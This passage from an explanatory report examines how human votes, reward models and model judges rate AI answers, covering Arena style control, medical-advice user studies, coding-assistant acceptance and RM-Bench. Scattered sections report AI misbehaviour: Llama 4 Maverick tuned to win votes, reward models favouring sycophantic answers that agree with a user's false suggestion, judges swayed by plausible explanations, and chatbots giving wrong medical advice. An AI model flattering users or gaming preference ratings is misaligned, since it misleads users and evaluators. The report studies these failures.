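| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time if the models were equally strong and the formatting matched. The weight on lists falls by more than two-thirds once the formula includes length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

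Even small weights can change a model's rank a lot when many models have similar scores. These are some of the changes in rank when LMSYS applied all four corrections, with ties allowed.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th to 6th | 4th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
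| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

In LMSYS's figures, Llama 3.1 405B gained one place on hard questions and none overall, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first in both rankings.

In April 2025 Arena also began correcting its rankings for emoji and tone. A Google language model classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. With these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates don't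 adjust for which models wrote the answers, so very positive answers may have won more often because stronger models tended to write them.

Arena now seems to apply style control by default, at least on its main text leaderboard. In August 2025 it announced that the leaderboard for search-assisted answers would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected those votes differently, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. The changelog doesn't list the features in the current correction, so it is unclear whether they include emoji and tone. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for comparisons that begin as ordinary chats. In those comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

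### Slower answers that users prefer

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that applies a similar correction to votes collected in a different setting. Registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers to compare that model's answer with a rival's, with both names hidden. Users can decline before they see either answer, and the four voting options include "both good" instead of a tie.

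The formula includes the differences in tokens, formatting and loading time, the last because users watch both answers appear. It also has a term for the model already in use. Before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three style corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

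Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, an answer could gain votes for reasons unrelated to its content or wording. But some models are slow because they do extra reasoning before they reply, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped on difficult questions. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and the correction may have removed some credit it had earned for better answers.

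### What the correction removes and what it misses

The same doubt applies to length. Suppose the clear, good advice to the driver also explained what to do if she had already started the engine. It would be longer and more useful, and if voters preferred it because it was more useful, style control would still attribute part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Estimating a separate strength for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the same model may write more when there is more to say.

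Researchers can check whether style control removes bias or quality by comparing the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did this in *What Wins a Vote?* with 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They measured how closely the raw and adjusted rankings followed models' scores on several benchmarks. If style control removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should follow those scores more closely than the raw one.

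| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad measure) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks that had enough models, though each difference could be due to chance. The fuller adjustment, which also covered length, vocabulary and sentence structure, lowered it for six of the seven. These results give no sign that style control brings a ranking closer to what models can do. The evidence is limited because the comparison lacked some of the models whose ranks change most. For example, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026 with style control on, but Zilinskas and colleagues had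 no matching score for it on the Epoch index.

Style control also doesn't adjust for most of what makes an answer clear. The jargon-filled advice to the driver has 22 words and the plain version 16, and neither has a header, a list or any bold text, so style control would adjust only for length. Because voters generally favour longer answers, a win for the plain version would raise its model's strength score slightly more than usual. The jargon would lower the other model's adjusted score just as an error in its advice would.

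A long list of countable features explains little about individual votes. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a formula to votes using which models were competing and how the answers were formatted, and it predicted the winner in 63.5% of those votes. Adding length and the language measures raised that to 64.2%.

Standard readability formulas also added little in the French data, but an average can hide opposite reactions to difficult prose. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and let preferences vary with the question. Voters tended to favour more complex language in answers about mathematics and coding, and simpler language in most answers that gave practical guidance. The driver's dislike of jargon would then be fairly typical, but her vote still wouldn't show whether she failed to understand the advice or understood it and found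 it tiresome.

Some sites check that voters had time to read. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena that ran for four days at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. The organisers also included comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. These checks catch people who click without reading, but someone who reads a jargon-filled answer slowly and misunderstands it would still pass.

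The "both are bad" button is the only one on Arena that lets voters judge answers against a standard instead of each other, but voters can choose it more often over time even when the answers have not changed. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase held for the same voter judging the same pair. Among votes that named a winner, however, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share in 2024 as in 2023. Better models had probably raised people's expectations, though voters may also have become quicker to spot flaws.

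### Is good presentation a bias?

LMSYS doesn't treat every effect of style on Arena votes as a mistake. It wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and it presented style control as a way to separate the two effects. A good argument for counting style is that people have to read the answers they get, and a list of steps may help a reader more than the same steps in a dense paragraph. A ranking that ignored presentation would reward a model for sound advice even if people couldn't follow it.

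Caoui's estimates lend this some support. He used people's votes on chatbot answers to estimate how much more users gained from the chatbots available in July 2025 than from those available a year earlier. For the average user, he attributed 61% of the gain to more capable models and the rest to qualities such as tone, readability and formatting. These qualities accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance. But his method counts whatever voters prefer as a benefit, so it can't show whether a friendlier answer helped them more or only pleased them.

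Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that Arena's voters reward confident errors. It says voters skim for about two seconds and choose whatever is long, well formatted and full of emoji. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. In the other, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

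The cake-pan error is easy to confirm. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who followed the winning answer would have far too much batter or far too little. Surge also says the user chose the answer because it looked more confident, but the vote doesn't record a reason. People often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so the voter may have read both replies carefully and still been unable to tell which was right.

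The 52% is harder to interpret. In the main text of its article, Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how the reviewers checked the facts. If every vote named a winner, a reviewer who tossed a coin would have disagreed with about half, so 52% would mean that the votes were almost unrelated to the reviewers' judgments. That could happen if the sample contained many close calls, or if Surge had looked for bad votes.

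*Search Arena* (2025) reports much better agreement. Three experts reviewed 100 comparisons of search-assisted answers and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. However, the paper doesn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, and it warns that only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted from it. An outside expert may judge the content better than that person but still misunderstand what they wanted.

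Surge also says that Arena has no quality control, which is no longer accurate. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This should catch people who vote arbitrarily, but it would miss careful voters who repeatedly believe invented facts, because their voting patterns would look normal.

Surge's best evidence that models can exploit voters' tastes is Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta entered a version that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Goedecke reports that it ranked second and that the public version ranked 32nd. The gap shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for these votes. We can't attribute all of it to style, because the two versions may also have differed in content quality.

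### Votes and correctness

No independent analysis of Arena's released votes from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked a large sample of the answers for correctness. The closest is Caoui's, which estimated how voters respond to a model's benchmark scores and to the tone, formatting and readability of its answer. Voters tended to prefer answers from models that score well on tests of knowledge, whatever the type of question. High coding scores made voters more likely to prefer a model's answers in mathematics and coding, but less likely in writing and casual conversation.

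A model's knowledge scores still make a difference to Arena votes after accounting for style. Voters therefore respond to something besides presentation, unless those scores also reflect good writing that Caoui's measures miss. He also found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers. That preference is reasonable when the model knows the answer, but Hosking and colleagues found that lay raters are less likely to notice factual errors when an answer sounds confident.

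A benchmark score describes a model's average performance, so even a model with an excellent score can get a particular question wrong. Researchers would have to check the answers in a random sample of the released conversations to find out how often voters choose a wrong answer over a right one. They would also need a controlled experiment to find out how much of that is due to presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

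## Ratings compared with whether the answer achieved its aim

An Arena vote records what someone thought of an answer, usually before they have used it. If the stranded driver doesn't understand the jargon and turns the key, only someone who saw her do it would know that the answer had failed. Researchers have checked outcomes in this way for medical advice, computer code and research proposals.

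### Medical advice that people didn't take away

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do about a set of symptoms, as if the symptoms were their own. Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

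Participants in three of the groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
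|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and did about equally well at choosing the level of care. The models themselves often chose the wrong level of care, so bad advice could explain many of the users' mistakes on that question. The question about conditions is a more useful test of communication, because the models themselves nearly always named a relevant condition, but most of their users didn't.

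### Information lost in both directions

The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when the models were given the full scenario. One reason is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model.

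An exam question gives a model a case that someone has already organized, whereas a patient may not know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

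More information was lost between the model and the participant. About half of the people whose conversation contained a relevant condition left it out of their answer, even assuming that everyone who named one had learned it from the chatbot.

The two losses make an answer fail in different ways. If a patient doesn't mention her stiff neck, the model may give advice that suits an ordinary headache but is wrong for her. That is a content failure, even though it began with poor communication. If the model names the right condition and she doesn't take it in, that is a communication failure. A doctor grading the transcript would give credit for naming the condition and might never learn that she had missed it.

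### Other explanations for the medical results

The poor results in these conversations may not reflect a communication failure, because the content was only partly good. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The explanations may have been too unclear to help participants choose, or the conversations may have contained no good reason to prefer one condition to another.

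Some of the advice was wrong. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended the Australian emergency number.

Participants may also have understood a correct suggestion but not believed it. One seemed to hold back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later. Another relied on the chatbot's manner, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

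Scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer needed only one match with the doctors' list, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances than a participant who named one. Low effort may also have contributed, since participants weren't ill and earned £2.25. But the control group had the same pay, scenarios and scoring, so neither factor explains why the chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than people with a search engine.

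Bean and colleagues could have separated misunderstanding from disbelief by asking participants what the chatbot had told them. Someone who could repeat the right suggestion but hadn't used it must have understood it. The study also lacks ratings of individual answers. Participants rated how much they trusted language models in general, so we can't tell whether they liked the answers that didn't help them.

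Tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The study used chatbots from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will mean better results with real users.

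### Code that programmers accept

Programmers judge code suggestions by accepting or ignoring them, and a company that sells a coding assistant can easily count those choices. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these counts reflect how much the assistant helps. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions they could accept with the tab key, and some had a chat window from which they could copy code.

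| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved its users more than a minute, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b saved no time. Yet CodeLlama-7b got higher ratings from its users, who also accepted its code more often. According to the abstract, programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance".

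The figures support only a weaker conclusion. GPT-3.5 came first in every column, so the mismatch depends on CodeLlama-34b. That model's time saving and its lower acceptance rate than CodeLlama-7b could both be due to chance, because each version of the assistant had only about 25 to 35 users. No model clearly changed how many tasks people finished.

The comparison between chat and autocomplete assistants is better evidence. Participants rated chat significantly more helpful, although they performed about equally well with either. They may have valued the explanations, or just enjoyed being able to ask questions.

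Participants' comments suggest that a low acceptance rate can reflect either content or delivery, and the rate alone doesn't show which. In just over half of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, participants complained that it ignored the context, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Complaints about its chat version were more often about speed, since it took about 10 seconds to reply, compared with about five for the smaller model.

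Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out and then delete it. They kept code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the time savings better than acceptance does, although code kept for a minute may not work.

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison with current coding agents, but other evidence also shows that what programmers think of AI help can differ from what they achieve with it. *AIDev* (2026), mainly a dataset of code changes written by AI agents, cites research in which the share of suggestions programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than rough measures of output were. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, summarised in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*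 (2026), experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed otherwise. They misjudged the overall effect even though they rejected much of the AI's code, accepting only 44% of it according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself may not apply to current ones.

### Research proposals before and after someone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 research proposals that experts had already scored. The proposals were all about ways of prompting language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of them, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher received a random proposal from the topics they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A new group of experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where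 the ideas had come from.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. They started ahead and finished behind, although with only 43 projects the final gap could be due to chance. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original plan, so careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain their larger drop.

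Polished prose also probably doesn't explain the AI's early lead, because the researchers had put all the proposals into a common style before the first review. At that stage, reviewers seem to have assumed the methods would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, nearly all the reviews discussed the actual results, and reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

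Proposals can also earn credit for plans that nobody carries out. One AI-generated idea included a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, and a reviewer called that a potential major contribution. The researcher who implemented the idea used a model to judge the answers instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Si and colleagues found six such substitutions, all in AI-generated ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the main result.

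Three of the four average scores for human ideas hardly moved, but this doesn't show that the individual scores were more trustworthy than those for AI ideas, because scores can change order while their average stays the same. Among the human ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between excitement about the proposal and excitement about the finished project was −0.32. With so few ideas, even that negative figure could be due to chance, and disagreement between reviewers would weaken any correlation. Still, these results give no sign that a reviewer's score for a proposal predicts much about how the project will turn out.

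In the medical study, people failed to get good content out of an answer. Here, reviewers overrated content that they had no way to check, and they could not have learned from clearer writing whether the method worked. Even when an expert who isn't swayed by style scores the content of such a proposal, the score is only a prediction of whether the method will work.

### Asking again as a sign of misunderstanding

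Following up every answer with an experiment takes a lot of work, but ordinary conversations sometimes contain signs of trouble. The driver might reply, "What does lubricity mean?", or type her question again in different words. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in conversations with OpenAI models, taken from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

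They treated a repair, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", as a sign of failure. They did the same with a reformulation, which repeats a request in other words, and a restart, in which the user begins a new session within half an hour to repeat or correct the old request. They took a request for clarification as a sign that the user was unsure. But they counted an ordinary follow-up, such as "Can you make it longer?", as a sign of success because it builds on an answer the user has understood, so a long conversation is not in itself evidence of trouble.

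Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of users' turns with the chatbots, compared with about 7% when a person played the assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. The chatbots rarely tried to prevent misunderstandings. They asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked them for it in 6%. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

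Trouble in a conversation also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance of a repair or similar signal was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% in the turn after such a signal. One misunderstanding may lead to the next, or some requests may be harder from the beginning.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed only moderately with the researchers'. The people in MultiWOZ were also doing different tasks, so the 23% and the 7% aren't strictly comparable. A larger problem is that users make repairs after different kinds of failure. The user who wanted JavaScript had understood the Python code, but the chatbot had misread the request. A user who corrects a false claim may write something very similar, but in that case the content is wrong.

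A lack of follow-up is even harder to interpret. The driver might read the jargon, take it to mean she can drive gently, and close the chat without knowing she has misunderstood. Counting repairs finds only the failures that users notice and bother to correct.

### Testing what readers understood

A comprehension test can detect misunderstandings that readers don't notice. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) used one to test whether a language model could make difficult texts easier while losing as little content as possible. People read either an original text or its simplified version, assigned at random, and then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version got 3.9 percentage points more of the questions right and rated the text 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

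The gain was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text while answering. Feld and colleagues' experiment with edited economics papers had no test like this.

Each measure would tell us something different about the driver.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether she leaves the engine off | Why she did or didn't |
| Comprehension test | Whether she can say what the answer told her to do | Whether the advice was right, and whether she will follow it |
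| Follow-up turns | Whether she asks what a word means or repeats her question | Misunderstandings she hasn't noticed |
| Satisfaction | Whether she liked the answer | Damage she hasn't discovered yet |

Task success is the measure closest to the answer's aim, but it doesn't show by itself why an answer failed. If a driver who shouldn't start her engine does so after reading an AI's answer, the advice may have been wrong, or she may have misunderstood or ignored it. A comprehension test narrows this down. If the advice was sound and she can repeat it but starts the car anyway, clearer wording is unlikely to help.

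### When satisfied users have failed

Satisfaction is the easiest of these measures to collect, and it sometimes follows success closely. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) studied conversations with voice assistants and found a correlation of 0.87 between users' ratings and the share of each task's steps that the assistant completed. But one assistant completed 64.1% of the steps and scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while another completed 61.2% and scored 4.43. The researchers attributed such differences to how natural, quick and effortless the conversation felt.

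*GAUGE* (2026) found that ratings of how satisfying a conversation was carried essentially no information about whether the task had succeeded. Three people rated 150 transcripts of an AI agent dealing with a simulated user, without knowing whether the agent had done what the task required. They agreed well with one another, so good agreement between raters doesn't show that they are measuring success. When the researchers cut a transcript off partway through the task, it earned no credit for success but averaged 4.6 out of 7 for satisfaction, the highest of all the versions they had deliberately made worse.

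An automatic check of whether the agent had resolved the task under the rules did better. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. A similar check without access to the task or the agent's actions gave results much like the satisfaction ratings.

Much of the difference between these results may come from what the raters could see. Someone who asks a voice assistant to do something can often tell whether it has done it. The raters in *GAUGE* were reading other people's conversations, where a polite and confident agent looks the same whether or not it has made the right change to an account. Satisfaction ratings are likely to be most misleading when the rater can't see the result.

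Users can also be dissatisfied when an agent has completed its task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found this when it tested agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. It scored the agents against a standard instruction, but each user phrased the request differently and might have wanted something slightly different. A low rating could then be a better measure of whether the agent had achieved the user's aim than the official score. However, language models played the users, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were a poor guide to how people behave.

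*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that programmers' satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and turned to fixing errors, so users do react to faults they run into. Other faults appear long after users have been asked for a rating. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* cites a study of software projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Work went faster for about two months, so a programmer who rated the tool in the first month would have had good reason to be pleased with it. The pace then returned to its earlier level, but the code stayed more complex.

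## Reward models and model judges

The raters in *GAUGE* judged conversations without seeing whether the agent had done its task. Similarly, a reward model usually scores an answer without testing the advice, so its standard for a good answer comes largely from the votes in its training data.

### How presentation gets into the score

A reward model lowers its training loss by predicting which answer won, whatever the reason for the win. Length is the simplest example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. If a reward model's only input were which answer is longer, and the longer one won 60% of the time, giving both answers the same score would produce an average loss of 0.693. Scoring the longer answer 0.41 points higher would predict a win 60% of the time and reduce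 the loss to 0.673, so training would move the model toward that lead. Adding a million votes with the same 60% rate would leave the best lead at 0.41.

A real reward model also takes the words as input, so length matters less if the model can judge content. But if raters voted purely on accuracy and longer answers happened to be accurate more often, a reward model that couldn't check the facts would learn to score longer answers higher, even though the raters had no preference for length. Presentation can therefore affect the score either because raters liked it or because it correlates with something the reward model can't judge.

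Collecting more of the same votes doesn't separate the effects of communication and content on ratings, but adding other kinds can help, such as votes that favor a plain, correct answer over a polished, wrong one.

### Nine comparisons for each pair of answers

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues published in 2025, tests reward models on such pairs. Its questions cover chat, code, maths and safety. Each has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, both detailed and formatted with headings, bold text or lists. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. Here is how often an imaginary reward model might score the right answer higher.

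| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 48% | 38% |
| Detailed | 86% | 72% | 55% |
| Detailed and formatted | 93% | 82% | 74% |

The *easy* score averages the three cells in which the right answer has the more elaborate style: (86 + 93 + 82)/3 = 87%. The *normal* score averages the diagonal, where the styles match: (70 + 72 + 74)/3 = 72%. The *hard* score averages the three cells in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style: (48 + 38 + 55)/3 = 47%, slightly worse than chance.

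A reward model that ignored style would have similar easy, normal and hard scores. The 40-point gap between easy and hard therefore measures how much style influences this model's choices. The model also makes errors that style can't explain, since on the normal comparisons, where the answers match in style, it picks the wrong one 28% of the time.

Published scores look much like this. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models with about eight billion parameters each. They scored 84% to 92% on easy comparisons, 73% to 76% on normal ones and only 34% to 54% on hard ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a model with 70 billion parameters, which did little better on hard comparisons, scoring 52%.

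The choice of training data may matter more than model size. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, and Wang and colleagues describe the results as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these models, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 60% on the hard comparisons.

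*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims the best results of any open reward model, with an overall RM-Bench score of 76.1% for its larger model. But the paper's comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so it doesn't show this. An overall score also averages the easy and hard comparisons, which can hide a strong preference for style.

RM-Bench's plain answers are short or unformatted, but they aren't confusing. The clear advice to the driver, "No. Don't start the engine", would count as a plain answer, but the jargon about lubricity doesn't obviously fit the design. A reward model could therefore do well on the hard comparisons and still mark down a correct answer that is badly explained. The short versions may also lack useful detail.

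Wu and Aji's correct but ungrammatical answers come closer to testing the effect of bad explanation, but most readers could still have understood them. A better test would compare a correct answer in confusing prose with a wrong answer in clear prose, after checking that people can't follow the confusing one.

### Biases that remain in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led a major leaderboard at the time. The others were a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

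To test for length bias, the researchers collected a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a right answer (171 words on average) to each of a set of school maths problems. They then had a language model pad the right answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that responded only to the maths would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

The older model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it often chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this created a bias against them. The padded answers are closer to good content expressed poorly than anything in RM-Bench, although a wordy answer isn't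 necessarily hard to follow.

In another test, researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They reasoned that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hesitant right answer, a hesitant wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. When only the right answer was hesitant, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Hesitation is partly a matter of tone, but it also helps a reader judge how far to trust the answer, so a reward model that penalises it discourages useful information as well as timid prose.

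Fein and colleagues also took only the questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a user's incorrect suggestion. The models then scored the suggested answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. This behaviour, known as sycophancy, rewards a false claim, so it is not mainly about presentation. The order of answer options also affected scores.

Finally, the researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model may therefore score text slightly higher when it sounds like a familiar chatbot, but the researchers warn that style and content are hard to separate in this test.

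### Explanations that sway model judges

Model judges showed signs of a halo effect when Sunkavalli had them grade essays. When a judge reads an explanation along with an answer, a convincing explanation might make a wrong answer look right.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model saw an image, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation beside each answer.

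| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

False acceptance rose about as much as false rejection fell, so overall accuracy dropped only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

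Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to describe what had happened. It separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called $d'$, from its general willingness to accept, called the criterion $c$. If $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d' = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{right rejected}),$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{right rejected})\,].$$

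With no explanation, the average rates of 42.4% and 23.3% give $d' = 0.54$ and $c = -0.46$. With a plain justification, 29.7% and 12.6% give $d' = 0.61$ and $c = -0.84$. The judges accepted more answers of both kinds, but their ability to tell the two kinds apart hardly changed. The researchers found the same pattern when they analyzed each judge separately.

The judges' lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these results. On an easier set of questions, they answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly. Persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

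The judges seem to have responded to reasons that appeared to support the particular answer, not just to polish. An explanation that mentioned nothing specific to the picture made them slightly less likely to accept the answer, and one borrowed from another question made them much less likely to. The more rhetorical persuasion techniques also worked no better than the restrained ones. When the answer was wrong, the reasons offered for it could be false content, like the invented statistics that convinced Wen and colleagues' raters.

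Four people rated each explanation in a sample of 60 items from 1 to 5 for readability (whether it was well written) and coherence (whether it read as reasoning for the proposed answer, whether or not that answer was right).

| Explanation | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanations, average | 4.75 | 4.54 |
| Borrowed from another question | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Generic | 3.23 | 1.96 |

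The plausible explanations scored higher than the average of the two controls, by 2.62 points on coherence but only 1.09 on readability. Raters found the borrowed explanations fairly readable but recognised that they gave no reason for the answer, so the raters didn't simply give well-written text high marks for everything. This distinction was easy to make, though, because a passage about disease rates in Tajikistan plainly doesn't explain an answer about GDP in Ethiopia. There were also only 11 or 12 items for each type of explanation, and the raters did not score whether the explanations' claims were true.

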